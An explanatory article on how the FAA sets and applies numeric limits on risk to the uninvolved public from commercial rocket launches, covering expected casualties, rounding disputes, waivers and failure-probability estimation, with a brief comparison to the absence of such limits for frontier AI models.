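# Numeric limits on risk to the public, from rocket launch licences to frontier AI

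## What a launch licence limits, and whom it protects

A private company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket from the United States. Under the licence, the company may launch only if it can show that the launch would cause, on average, no more than 0.0001 casualties among people who have nothing to do with it. This means that 10,000 identical launches would be expected to kill or seriously injure at most one bystander in total. The question of how much risk a firm may impose on people who never agreed to it now also arises for the most capable AI models, but no such numeric limit exists for them.

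### One office, two duties

Congress created the launch licence in the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 and put the Department of Transportation in charge of licensing, which it handles through the FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), anyone launching from US territory needs a licence, and so do US citizens who launch from abroad. Government agencies that fly their own missions are responsible for their own safety.

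The office must protect public health and safety, property, national security and foreign policy interests. It must also "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches. Under *Organization and Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, the Associate Administrator who licenses launches must also promote them. Congress favored the industry slightly more in the statute's opening findings, in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, where it called for regulating private launches "only to the extent necessary" to meet international obligations and protect the public. Elsewhere in the U.S. Code, Congress gave the department 180 days to decide on an application and told it to speed up reviews and lighten the burden on applicants.

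Peter DeFazio, a congressman who chaired the House transportation committee, called in 2021 for an end to this "dual mandate". He cited aviation as a precedent, where the FAA had to promote airlines as well as police them until Congress removed the promotional role, as Air Freight News recounted. At a hearing that Defense Daily covered, DeFazio said the 1996 crash of a ValuJet airliner had exposed the conflict after people had denied there was a problem. Mike Gold, an industry executive, told Defense Daily that promotion and safety are "complementary" because the office engages with companies in a way that few regulators do. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* says some members of Congress remain doubtful.

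The ValuJet precedent fits launches only loosely, because that crash killed the people on board, while the launch limits protect people on the ground. For launches, having a numeric limit helps keep the two duties apart. An applicant can normally satisfy an FAA launch rule by showing that an alternative is equally safe, but eCFR's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* doesn't allow this for the limits on collective and individual risk. An official who wants to help a company past those limits therefore has to change the rule or grant a waiver, which the statute allows if the waiver is in the public interest and will not jeopardise public safety. The FAA announced such a waiver for SpaceX's Starship rocket in *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*.

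Pressure to license launches faster is strong. In July 2026 the FAA proposed giving itself the power to waive environmental and other requirements from 13 federal laws, according to Reuters' *US FAA proposes streamlining of commercial space licensing rules* (2026). A broader overhaul of licensing should follow in 2027, according to Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026).

### Casualties, third parties and averages

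In launch rules, a *casualty* is a person killed or seriously injured. Minor injuries such as bruises don't count. An accident that kills one person and seriously injures two causes three casualties.

*Third parties*, or the uninvolved public, are people who take no part in the launch and have not agreed to its risk. If a rocket with four passengers flies over an island of 3,000 people, the islanders are third parties but the passengers are not. The safety regulations usually use the term "the public", which includes visitors at the launch site and the staff of rival launch companies. The insurance rules use "third party", with a slightly different meaning. eCFR's *Definitions* counts government employees as third parties even when they are working on the launch.

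Passengers get a different kind of protection. The company must tell them in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and they must consent in writing. Until 2028, Congress lets the FAA regulate passenger safety only in response to a death, a serious injury or an event that nearly caused either.

*Failure probability* is the chance that a vehicle fails in a defined way during a defined operation. A rocket that fails on one flight in 50 has a failure probability of 0.02 per flight. The real figure is often higher. In *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort*, the FAA's Wilde (2019) put it at around 0.01 for the most reliable expendable rockets and near 0.3 for the first flights of new ones from experienced manufacturers. A rocket that fails this often can still meet a limit of 0.0001 casualties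 because most failures hurt no bystander. In *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023), the GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 50 mishaps in 433 commercial launches between 2000 and early 2023, and no deaths or serious injuries among the public.

*Individual risk* is the probability that one particular person becomes a casualty. A lighthouse keeper with a one-in-a-million chance of being killed or seriously injured by a launch has an individual risk of 0.000001.

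*Expected casualties*, written Ec, measure the risk to everybody together. To find Ec, an analyst multiplies the number of casualties in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products:

Ec = (p₁ × c₁) + (p₂ × c₂) + …

Suppose a launch has a 1-in-50,000 chance of an accident with three casualties, a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident with four, and no other way of hurting bystanders. The expected number of casualties, Ec, is then 0.00006 + 0.00004 = 0.0001, exactly at the limit.

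Wilde uses lightning to explain how individual and collective risk are related. The average number of people lightning kills each year is a collective risk, and dividing it by the world's population gives the risk to an individual. Conversely, adding up the individual risks of everyone exposed gives Ec. If a hundred people each face a one-in-a-million risk, Ec is 0.0001. A launch past a few farmhouses is therefore likely to reach the limit on individual risk first, while a launch past a city is likely to reach the collective limit first. At the collective limit of 0.0001, the average risk across a million people is one in ten billion.

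It is easy to misread an Ec of 0.0001 as a forecast that somebody will get hurt, only not very much. No launch can injure a ten-thousandth of a person, of course. Nor is Ec strictly a probability (Wilde points out that it can exceed one), but it does put a ceiling on a probability. Write P(1) for the chance of exactly one casualty, P(2) for exactly two, and so on. Then

Ec = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + …

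whereas the chance that anyone at all gets hurt is P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + …, which can never be larger. For a launch at the limit, then, the chance of even one casualty is at most 1 in 10,000. If the calculation is right, the proper forecast for that launch is that nobody will get hurt, and it will be correct at least 99.99% of the time.

Because Ec is an average, it is also the same for a launch with a 1-in-10,000 chance of hurting one person and a launch with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of hurting 100, although most people would not regard those risks as the same. The FAA has a separate rule for rare accidents with many casualties, shown in the last row of the table below.

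The limit applies to each launch, with no cap on the yearly total. According to *U.S. Space Dominance* (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2026), the US government expects to support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030 and perhaps 10,000 launches a year by 2035. If each carried the maximum permitted risk, 1,000 a year would mean one expected casualty per decade, and 10,000 would mean one per year. Wilde wrote that the FAA would re-examine its criteria from time to time, partly to account for how often rockets fly.

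### The limits in the regulation

The limits are in section 450.101 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of eCFR's *Safety Requirements*. The section belongs to Part 450, the set of launch and reentry rules that has governed all FAA launch licensing since March 2026.

| Measure | Who or what it covers | Limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
| Collective risk | The public, except people in aircraft and neighbouring operations personnel | 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties (1 in 10,000) |
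| Collective risk | Neighbouring operations personnel | 2 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties (1 in 5,000) |
| Individual risk | Any one member of the public, except neighbouring operations personnel | 1 × 10⁻⁶ probability of casualty (1 in a million) |
| Individual risk | Any one of the neighbouring operations personnel | 1 × 10⁻⁵ probability of casualty (1 in 100,000) |
| Aircraft risk | Aircraft, through hazard areas that the operator sets up | 1 × 10⁻⁶ probability of impact with debris able to cause a casualty |
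| Loss of function | Critical assets, such as national security facilities | 1 × 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Loss of function | Critical payloads, which are costly or hard to replace | 1 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) |
| Conditional expected casualties: the average number if a given failure happens | Areas outside the control of the operator or site, for any reasonably foreseeable failure | 1 × 10⁻³, unless the operator relies on flight abort or demonstrated reliability |

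Neighbouring operations personnel are people who have safety, security or other critical work to do at the launch site, or at an adjacent one, during another operator's launch. They know about the launch, while the island's 3,000 residents may not. The FAA accepts twice the collective risk and ten times the individual risk for them that it accepts for the rest of the public.

The limits on collective and individual risk apply to the combined risk from three hazards: falling debris, toxic releases, and the distant effects of a blast. The FAA judges any other hazard case by case. A reentry from orbit has its own limits, which are the same as those for a launch for people, aircraft and critical assets.

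The collective limit, 1 × 10⁻⁴, has only one significant figure, so a launch can exceed it by almost 50% and still pass. It replaced an earlier limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each hazard separately. In *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), the FAA expected that launches with an Ec of up to 149 × 10⁻⁶ would stop needing waivers, because 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ rounds down to 1 × 10⁻⁴. The FAA argued that estimates of Ec are too uncertain to justify a second digit.

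New proposals concern only the conditional rule in the last row. On 9 November 2026 the FAA published three proposed changes to how operators show protection against accidents with many casualties, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). The changes are not in force, and the public can comment until 9 December.

### From hazard analysis to the decision to fly

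The calculation sits inside a longer procedure. An applicant goes through it roughly in this order.

1. The company consults the FAA about the scope of the licence and the methods it plans to use. These talks are compulsory, and they don't count toward the 180 days.
2. It carries out a hazard analysis. For each phase of flight it identifies the failures that could endanger the public, the systems on which safety depends, and the moments at which they matter. It then chooses how to control the danger. It may use flight abort, which means deliberately ending a flight to keep debris away from people. It may fly a vehicle without enough energy to reach anyone, or aim an unguided rocket to correct for the wind. Where none of these is enough, it has to work through every foreseeable hazard, its likelihood and severity, and the measures against it.
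3. It calculates the risks and compares them with the limits. The FAA must accept the method of calculation before it will accept the application, and the results have to agree with past mishaps and tests or err on the side of caution.
4. It submits the application. Once the FAA accepts this as complete enough to review, the 180-day clock starts, though the agency can stop it while it waits for missing information. In September 2025 the FAA put its average over the previous two years at 93 days.
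5. The FAA reviews the safety case, the payload and the environmental effects, and consults the Departments of Defense and State about national security and foreign policy. It also works out how much insurance the company needs. For this it counts losses to third parties that have at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening, up to a legal ceiling of $500 million.
6. The FAA issues the licence, which lasts at most five years and can cover many launches from several sites. By March 2026 the FAA (2026) had issued 14 under the current rules.
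7. Before each launch the company confirms that the risk is within the limits. As Wilde described the rule when the FAA proposed it, the company can do this in advance, for every condition in which it would be willing to fly, or during the countdown with the latest data. A safety official brings any problems to the company's mission director, who must see that they are dealt with and who then gives the final approval to fly.

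The person who says "go" works for the company. The FAA has set the limit and examined the method, but on launch day it relies on the operator to apply both honestly. After the flight, the operator must compare the flight data with its assumptions and resolve any mismatch before that vehicle flies again.

### The comparison with frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The closest equivalent of liftoff is deployment, when a developer puts a model to use. The developer may offer the model to customers over the internet, publish its weights (the numbers that make it work) so that anyone can run a copy, or use it only internally. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall published weights. Third parties are people who have no part in developing or using the model but could still be harmed, such as the patients of a hospital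 whose computers a criminal has disabled with a model's help. Users are somewhat like a rocket's passengers because they have chosen to take part, but few of them have received a written briefing on the risks. A launch company can identify the area under the flight path where its third parties are, while a frontier model's third parties could be almost anyone, for as long as the model remains in use.

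As of December 2026, no government licenses frontier models against a numeric limit on casualties; AI laws and the companies' own safety frameworks work mostly by other means. People compare rockets and AI because in both cases a private firm does something that it and its customers value, while strangers bear a small chance of serious harm. For rockets, the government has set how small that chance must be, and it can refuse a company permission to launch if the calculated risk is too high. Whether the same could work for AI depends a good deal on how well the risk can be calculated. A launch lasts minutes or hours, instruments record how it fails, and by 2023 the FAA had more than 400 flights to count. AI developers have no comparable record for the harms that worry people most.

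## How the launch limit was chosen

The FAA took its first limit on collective risk from the US Air Force. In 1999 it was writing rules for commercial launches from federal ranges, government-run launch sites such as Cape Canaveral. The Air Force already limited launches there to 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties each, or 30 casualties in a million launches. The FAA adopted the same limit for falling debris only.

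A year later the agency proposed to extend the limit to launches from any site, and to make the same 30 × 10⁻⁶ cover toxic releases and distant blast effects as well. Commenters objected that this was too strict. The FAA later wrote in the Federal Register (2014) that it had thought a single limit on the total would be "ideal", but had no historical data to support a number above 30 × 10⁻⁶. It also saw a problem with adding the three risks together. Cautious analysts assume that everybody is indoors near glass when they estimate blast injuries, but that many people are outdoors when they estimate injuries from a toxic cloud, so the sum counts some people as both indoors and outdoors. In 2006 the FAA therefore gave each hazard its own limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶.

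This had an odd result, which the FAA pointed out. A rocket with a risk of 30 × 10⁻⁶ from each of the three hazards, or 90 × 10⁻⁶ in total, could fly. A rocket with a risk of 31 × 10⁻⁶ from debris and none from the other two hazards could not, although it was about a third as dangerous.

### From 30 to 100

In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the old limit, the Air Force replaced it with a limit of 100 × 10⁻⁶ for the three hazards combined. NASA made the same change that year, after about 129 launches. Both agencies also gave reentries a separate allowance of 100 × 10⁻⁶. The FAA was still enforcing the old limit. This hindered government policy because NASA had begun paying private companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station, and every commercial flight there needed a waiver.

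In 2014 the FAA proposed to follow the other two agencies, and it did so in a rule that took effect in September 2016. It set the limit at 1 × 10⁻⁴ for debris, toxic release and blast combined. Adding these risks had been difficult, but the FAA reasoned that a casualty meant the same thing in all three calculations, because each counts only injuries of level 3 ("serious") or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a six-level scale that emergency medical staff use. The FAA also expected analysts to use realistic assumptions about where people are, and it noted that one hazard usually accounts for most of the risk. For a SpaceX launch in 2012, the estimates were 98 to 121 × 10⁻⁶ for debris, less than 10 × 10⁻⁶ for toxic release and almost zero for blast.

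The new rule relaxed the limit more for some rockets than for others. For a rocket that had used its full allowance for all three hazards, the limit rose from 90 to 100 × 10⁻⁶. For one whose risk came entirely from debris, it rose from 30 to 100 × 10⁻⁶, and in practice to 149 × 10⁻⁶ because of the rounding that commenters later argued about.

### Why 1 × 10⁻⁴

The FAA relied most heavily on precedent. It wrote that the Air Force and NASA had examined the data and settled on 100 × 10⁻⁶. But the three agencies do not seem to have reached this number independently. The FAA had originally copied the Air Force, and the Air Force and NASA had worked out their position partly through the Range Commanders Council, a body of US test ranges that publishes a common safety standard known as RCC 321. The published explanations of the number that the FAA cited also included two papers by Paul Wilde, its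 own specialist. The agencies' agreement is therefore good evidence that experienced people tolerated the risk, but weak evidence that they were right to do so.

The casualty-free record is an even weaker justification. In 2014 the FAA pointed to more than 100 US launches and reentries that hurt nobody on the ground, though their predicted risk was well above 100 × 10⁻⁶. The Space Shuttle routinely exceeded that level, and 20 shuttle reentries after the loss of Columbia in 2003 exceeded it by at least a factor of three. In 1998 the Air Force approved a Titan rocket launch at about 200 × 10⁻⁶.

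But these flights were too few to show a regulator which of the two limits is better. Twenty reentries at 300 × 10⁻⁶ would produce 0.006 casualties on average. The Air Force's 5,000 launches would have produced an average of 0.15 from any one hazard if each had been exactly at the limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶. If the true risk had been three times as high, the average would still have been only 0.45 and the chance of a clean record at least 55%, so a clean record was to be expected in either case.

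The FAA used this argument itself. When Orbital Sciences, a launch company, asked it to derive a more generous limit on individual risk from the historical record, the FAA replied that a record without casualties was the expected outcome after a few thousand launches. When two commenters made a similar point about the collective limit, the FAA answered that it was not relying on the record of a relatively small number of launches. That is hard to reconcile with its 2014 proposal, where it said it now had the historical data it needed to choose a higher limit.

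The FAA said it relied on its statute, which tells it to regulate only to the extent necessary. The Air Force and NASA had found that the data did not justify a limit below 100 × 10⁻⁶, so the FAA concluded that it could not justify one for private companies either. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a stricter limit. In the same document, the FAA kept the individual risk limit of one in a million because it had "insufficient evidence" to relax it, which puts the burden on whoever wants a looser limit. Both decisions left the FAA in line with the Air Force and NASA. The statute can rule out a pointless restriction, but somebody first has to decide how much safety is enough, because the statute gives no number for that.

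Of the arguments for the limit, only the comparison with other risks could in principle justify a particular level. *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry* (Wilde, 2014), a presentation to a United Nations committee, compared the risk from launches with the risks from several other activities.

| Activity | Risk or limit that Wilde cites |
|---|---|
| Launch at the limit | 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per launch |
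| Airliner flight, 1984–2003 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties on the ground per flight |
| Chemical plant in Santa Barbara County, California | 2.2 × 10⁻³ expected casualties per facility per year |
| Federal dams | 0.001 and 0.01 expected deaths per year, as thresholds for decisions |
| Cars | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ chance of death per person per year (2006) |

The table is easy to misuse because its rows use different units. A chemical plant operating at its limit for a year poses as much risk as 22 launches, each at its own limit. The figure for cars is an individual risk, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

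Range safety officials have used aviation as a comparison for longer than any other activity. The standard, which Wilde traces to the act of Congress that set up the Eastern Range at Cape Canaveral, is that a rocket should endanger people on the ground no more than aircraft overhead do. A single launch at the limit fails this test badly, because it is as dangerous to people below as 100 airliner flights, but Wilde compares the risks per year. Because launches were rare, he could recommend an annual risk about a third of aviation's, which he estimated would mean roughly one casualty worldwide in 50 years. The comparison gives less support to the per-launch limit as launches become more frequent.

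Wilde explains the choice of a limit three times lower, rather than an equal one, mostly by how people would react. He lists six "outrage factors" that tend to raise public concern: unfamiliarity, a poorly understood cause, unfair distribution of harm and benefit, dread of the consequences, lack of personal control, and distrust of whoever manages the risk. He rates launches as moderate overall, but high on lack of control and on unfairness, the latter because people are likely to think that few of them benefit. He adds that a serious accident would ground rockets for much longer than an air crash grounds airliners, and could "cripple the industry". Part of the case for a strict limit is therefore that it protects launch companies from the consequences of their own accidents.

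These are sensible reasons for setting the limit below aviation's, but they don't explain why it should be three times lower rather than two or ten. The choice of which risk to compare against matters even more. Wilde notes that limits for nuclear power are far lower than the risk from cars, and concludes that no single criterion suits every industry. Still, the comparison with aviation gives bystanders a reason that the precedents can't, which is that a rocket adds little to the risk they already live with from aircraft overhead. A bystander may object that airliners, unlike the rocket, at least carry people like her.

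The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020) justifies its limits by consistency with earlier criteria, the practice of other regulators, accident statistics and legal considerations. It also sets an annual limit of 0.003 expected casualties, which the FAA left out. Thirty launches at the full per-launch limit would reach that annual limit. The standard keeps the old figure of 30 × 10⁻⁶ as a guideline for expected deaths per mission.

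Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the regulator's tolerance for risk should match that in other high-hazard industries and take account of the risk that other launching countries accept. Comparisons among countries could become circular if each country relies on the others, but other industries provide an outside check.

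### Is 149 the same as 100?

To check a launch against the limit, a company adds the risks from debris, toxic release and blast, then rounds the total to one significant figure. In the FAA's worked example, the three risks are 90 × 10⁻⁶, 9 × 10⁻⁶ and 50 × 10⁻⁶. They total 149 × 10⁻⁶, which rounds to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and passes. A total of 151 × 10⁻⁶ would round to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and fail.

ACTA, a consultancy that analyses launch risks, accepted a limit of around 100 × 10⁻⁶ but objected to raising the number and dropping the digits at the same time. Together, it said, these changes put the effective limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice, and "the difference between 100 × 10⁻⁶ and 149 × 10⁻⁶ is real and significant." It offered three alternatives:

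- Follow RCC 321, which at that time required more analysis and more safety measures above 30 × 10⁻⁶, and more again above 100 × 10⁻⁶.
- Set the limit on the logarithm of Ec, which would have to be less than −4.0 to two significant figures.
- Write the limit as 9 × 10⁻⁵, so that rounding would let through nothing above 95 × 10⁻⁶.

The FAA denied that the difference was real. Uncertainty in Ec comes partly from chance, such as the wind on the day or how the debris scatters, and partly from ignorance, above all about how likely the rocket is to fail. Two accepted methods had given answers about 40% apart for the same Falcon 9 flight. The FAA argued that errors of that size make a second significant digit meaningless. It saw some merit in the graduated approach of RCC 321 but called it too large a change for this rulemaking, and it rejected the other two alternatives because they implied more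 precision than the estimates have. Several launch companies, including SpaceX and Lockheed Martin, supported using a single significant digit.

The FAA's premise is sound and, if anything, understated. The Range Commanders Council reports that in 2003 several ranges ran their risk programs on the same launch scenarios, and that in the one case where all of them produced a figure, the results spanned three orders of magnitude. If two rockets have estimated risks of 100 × 10⁻⁶ and 149 × 10⁻⁶, nobody can say that the second is more dangerous.

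The conclusion doesn't follow, because errors run in both directions and tend to cancel out over many launches unless the estimates are biased. If the estimates are right on average, 1,000 launches at 149 × 10⁻⁶ will cause an average of 0.149 casualties, and 1,000 launches at 100 × 10⁻⁶ will cause an average of 0.1. The first group is about 50% more dangerous, even if the difference can't be detected in a single flight.

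Rounding also doesn't remove the sharp line. It moves the line from 100 × 10⁻⁶ to 150 × 10⁻⁶, and a company still has to distinguish 149 from 151. If the estimates are too uncertain for a sharp line at 100, they are too uncertain for one at 150. The amount of slack also depends arbitrarily on the limit's first digit. Rounding adds 50% to a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴, 25% to a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and less than 6% to a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁵, though the estimates are equally uncertain in all three cases. ACTA's logarithm would have avoided this, because equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal percentage changes. Its cutoff would have been about 89 × 10⁻⁶, or 112 × 10⁻⁶ if a result of exactly −4.0 counted as a pass.

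The FAA's limit applies to a central estimate, and here the uncertainty about that estimate worked in the applicant's favour. Uncertainty could equally have been a reason for more caution, since a regulator who distrusts an estimate can require even a pessimistic version of it to stay under the limit.

ACTA had the better argument, but the extra risk was small, at about one casualty in 20,000 launches. The FAA could have openly proposed a limit of 150 × 10⁻⁶ and defended it on cost. It expected the new rule to make 38 waivers unnecessary over ten years and estimated the total saving at $8.3 million to $16.7 million. Each waiver would have taken the company and the agency thousands of hours of work between them. If all 38 launches flew at 149 × 10⁻⁶, the expected casualties would total 0.006.

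### Waivers, and a request for ten times more

The FAA had waived the old limit several times before it changed the rule. The first four waivers below are from its account in the Federal Register. The fifth is from the FAA's *Office of Commercial Space Transportation; Amended Waiver for Launch and Mission Risk* (2014).

| Year | Mission | Estimated risk (× 10⁻⁶) | Limit at the time (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
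| 2010 | SpaceX, first commercial station programme flight | 47, debris, launch and reentry together | 30 |
| 2012 | SpaceX, second station programme flight | 98 to 121, launch debris | 30 |
| 2013 | Orbital Sciences, station flight | Above 30 for blast; total within 100 | 30 |
| 2013 | SpaceX, research satellite for NASA | Above 30 for blast, but within 100 | 30 |
| 2014 | Orion, test flight of a NASA capsule | 164, launch debris | 30 |

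In 2010 the FAA reasoned that launch and reentry were separate events because SpaceX would check the capsule's health in orbit before deciding to bring it down. The risk from each was below 30 × 10⁻⁶. For the next three waivers the FAA used the Air Force's newer limit of 100 × 10⁻⁶. In the 2012 case only the low end of the risk estimate was below that limit, and the FAA counted this as a major point in favour. For Orion it allowed a risk above the Air Force's limit, and it later raised the allowance to 218 × 10⁻⁶. In 2016 it said that this figure had wrongly included debris due to fall after the rocket reached orbit.

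Blue Origin, the rocket company, argued that because government missions had flown with waivers at up to 1 × 10⁻³, that was the real limit. It said the FAA should put this limit in writing so that companies would not have to guess what the agency would waive.

The FAA refused, saying that too few casualty-free flights had exceeded 1 × 10⁻⁴ to justify departing from the Air Force and NASA. It also argued that a standing limit should be stricter than one a regulator might accept once for a special reason. Its own aviation rules likewise allow short-term risks orders of magnitude higher than long-term ones.

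That last point is a good answer to Blue Origin, because an exception requires somebody to give reasons for a particular flight, which nobody would have to do under a higher limit. But it doesn't fit the history perfectly. Shuttle flights routinely exceeded 100 × 10⁻⁶, and the FAA had used them in 2014 to support its own increase in the limit. A regulator that argues from what people have tolerated in the past needs some other principle to decide how far that argument can justify raising the limit.

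Waivers continued under the new limit. In 2024 SpaceX asked the FAA to allow a risk of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for Starship test flights that stop just short of orbit and come down in the Indian Ocean. A suborbital flight gets a single allowance, while an orbital flight gets one for launch and another for reentry. The FAA found that a Starship stranded in orbit and falling at random would pose a risk 40 to 50 times the limit. Staying just below orbit avoided that risk but halved the allowance. The FAA granted the waiver on condition that neither phase exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴.

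This seems right in substance, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2016 rule. At that time Sierra Nevada, another space company, asked for separate allowances for suborbital flights. The FAA refused because a suborbital vehicle is bound to come down after launch and nobody makes a decision in between, which is also true of a near-orbital Starship.

The public will see less of this reasoning in future. Under its *Policy Statement on its Practice for Publishing Waivers for Public Awareness* (2026), in force since May, the FAA publishes only approved waivers that set a precedent, not those that repeat earlier reasoning. It normally posts them on its website instead of in the Federal Register. Readers can therefore learn that the FAA grants a type of exception but not how often, which is close to what Blue Origin complained about.

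### Pressure to raise the limit again

In March 2026 the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, which the FAA had set up with industry and government members to review its launch rules, urged the agency to keep the risk limits under continual review and to consider raising them. The committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026) gives several reasons. The federal ranges adopted the limits more than 15 years ago. The limits may hold back launches on which the country increasingly depends, and they make inland launch sites hard to justify. They also push nearly all traffic over the sea, often over the same stretches, where the risk to ships builds up.

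The committee's best argument is that the present limit includes people on ships, whom the 2016 limit left out, but the FAA did not raise it to allow for the added risk. A launch that was legal under the old rules can therefore fail under the new ones without being any more dangerous. The committee asked the FAA either to adjust the limits or to go back to its earlier way of handling ships, and to explain its choice in writing.

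Its appeal to better technology is less convincing. If older models overstated the risk, finer ones will give lower estimates, and more launches will pass the existing limit. That is a reason to use the finer models, but it doesn't affect how much risk the public should bear.

The FAA suggested a different approach to the committee, in which each launch would have a limit based on the vehicle's capability, such as the mass it can carry to low orbit, and the whole industry would share an annual risk budget. Its size would reflect the industry's value to the nation, compared with other forms of transport.

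Suppose, for illustration, that the budget is 0.1 expected casualties a year and the industry can lift 10,000 tonnes. The allowance would then be 1 × 10⁻⁵ expected casualties per tonne. A rocket that can lift one tonne would have a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵, ten times stricter than today's. A rocket that can lift 100 tonnes would have a limit of 1 × 10⁻³, which is ten times looser than today's and is the number Blue Origin asked for.

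An annual budget would limit the total risk per year, which the FAA did not do when it adopted its limit per launch. It would also reward companies for carrying more on fewer flights. But it would constrain makers of small new rockets most, because those rockets fail often. People under the path of a very large rocket would face more risk than they do now, up to the limit on individual risk. A company's allowance would shrink when its competitors flew more, unless somebody enlarged the budget. Officials would also have to put a value on the industry, which they don't have to do under the present rule.

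Some members of the committee were "intrigued", but they did not agree unanimously on any approach.

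## Estimating how likely a rocket is to fail

To compare a launch with the limit, a company needs to estimate the launch's expected casualties, starting with the probability that the rocket fails. If the consequences of each failure stay the same, doubling this probability doubles the expected casualties from failures. Analysts can look up how many people live under a flight path, but they have to estimate the failure probability of a rocket that has never flown.

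The binding rule, section 450.131 of Title 14, is short, but the FAA's draft advisory circular on how to satisfy it, *Probability of Failure Analysis* (AC 450.131-1), is more than 60 pages long. Comments on the draft closed on 24 September 2025, according to the FAA's notice, *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025). The FAA does not seem to have issued a final version. The circular was missing in April 2026 from the agency's list of issued guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, and was also missing from the related circulars listed in a later FAA draft, *Guidance on Submitting an Application for a Part 450 Vehicle Operator License*. Companies may propose other methods whether or not the circular is final.

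### Phases, failures and scores

An analyst first divides the flight into phases that must cover all of it without overlapping. Within each phase, the chance of failure has to follow a single mathematical pattern, so moments of special danger get their own phases. Stage separation takes an instant, while the steady burn of a stage may last minutes. Smaller phases describe the flight better but leave fewer past failures for estimating the chance of failure in each, so the FAA asks analysts to strike a balance.

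Under the regulation, a vehicle fails if it does not complete a phase of normal flight, or if something goes wrong that could send a stage or its debris outside the normal range of paths, on that mission or on a later one of similar capability. Customers define failure differently. If a satellite reaches the right orbit but never switches on, the safety analyst still counts the launch as a success, though the satellite's owner does not. If a rocket falls well short of its expected performance but still reaches orbit because its payload is light, the customer is satisfied, but the analyst must count a failure because the rocket might have come down on somebody with a heavier payload aboard.

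This definition lets analysts learn from near misses, which helps when accidents are rare. But they must also judge what would have happened on a flight that never took place. To reduce disagreement, the FAA suggests a numerical test. The analyst calculates where a normally flying rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at a given moment, and draws an ellipse that should contain 97% of those points. If the corresponding point for the actual rocket lies outside an ellipse twice that size, the flight counts as a failure.

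The analyst then scores each phase of each past flight. If a rocket explodes during its first-stage burn, that burn counts as a failure and the later phases get no score, because the rocket never reached them. Ambiguous cases can get partial scores. Suppose a reusable booster lands and is then lost to a fuel leak, which could have destroyed it during either of two earlier burns. The analyst may score each of those burns as half a failure and half a success.

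The FAA works through an example with a two-stage rocket that has flown nine times. The first stage failed in four flights, so the second stage flew in only five and failed in two of them.

| | Attempts | Failures | Chance of failing once the phase begins | Chance that the phase begins | Chance of failing in this phase, seen from the launch pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 9 | 4 | 44% | 100% | 44% |
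| Stage 2 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 56% | 22% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Its total is 67%, which matches six failures in nine flights. Adding 44% and 40% instead would give 84%, which is too high because on some flights the second stage never had a chance to fail.

Within a phase the analyst normally assumes a constant failure rate, which means that a rocket still flying always has the same chance of failing in the next second. If P is the chance of failing once the phase begins and T is its length, the rate is

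h = −ln(1 − P) / T

The second stage in the example burns for an unrealistically short 8 seconds, so h = −ln(0.6) / 8 = 0.064 per second. The analyst needs a rate and not just a total because where debris lands depends on when the rocket fails. A company that wants to use a different pattern must have "clear and convincing evidence" for it.

### Choosing similar rockets

For a design with fewer than two flights, the analyst must use the record of other vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Statisticians call such a group a reference class.

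It isn't always obvious when a design is new. A rocket keeps its record after small changes, such as a different joint or better guidance software, and normally after repairs that follow an accident. A company therefore can't erase a failure by fixing the cause, but it may give that failure less weight if it can show that the fix works. Bigger changes make the old record less relevant or irrelevant. The FAA's examples of bigger changes include SpaceX's upgrade from Falcon 9 v1.0 to v1.1.

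Similarity depends partly on hardware, such as the propellants, the control system and how often the technology has flown before. It also depends on how the developer pursues reliability and on the organisation's safety culture, staff turnover and independent checks. Outsiders rarely see these things directly, so the FAA accepts indirect evidence. For example, if a customer has trusted a rocket with people or an expensive satellite, somebody has probably examined it closely. Different phases of a flight can have different reference classes. A winged vehicle returning from orbit may resemble a capsule during the most violent part of reentry, but not once it starts to glide.

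The FAA also observes that vehicles from "fail fast, fail forward" programmes, in which developers fly early and learn from failures, generally fail more often on their first flights than vehicles from traditional government programmes, in which developers try to remove weaknesses before launch. This comparison covers only early flights, so it doesn't show which approach eventually produces the more reliable rocket. But a company that flies early to learn from failures should not use the early record of a traditional government programme to estimate how likely its own rocket is to fail. If its rocket is more likely to fail, the company has to keep the public safe by other means, such as a remote flight path.

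A new rocket's chance of failure depends heavily on its developer's experience. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) reports a search of worldwide launches of new rockets from 1980 to 2002. Developers who had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts. Experienced developers, meaning those with at least one rocket whose demonstrated failure probability was 33% or less, failed in 5 of 18.

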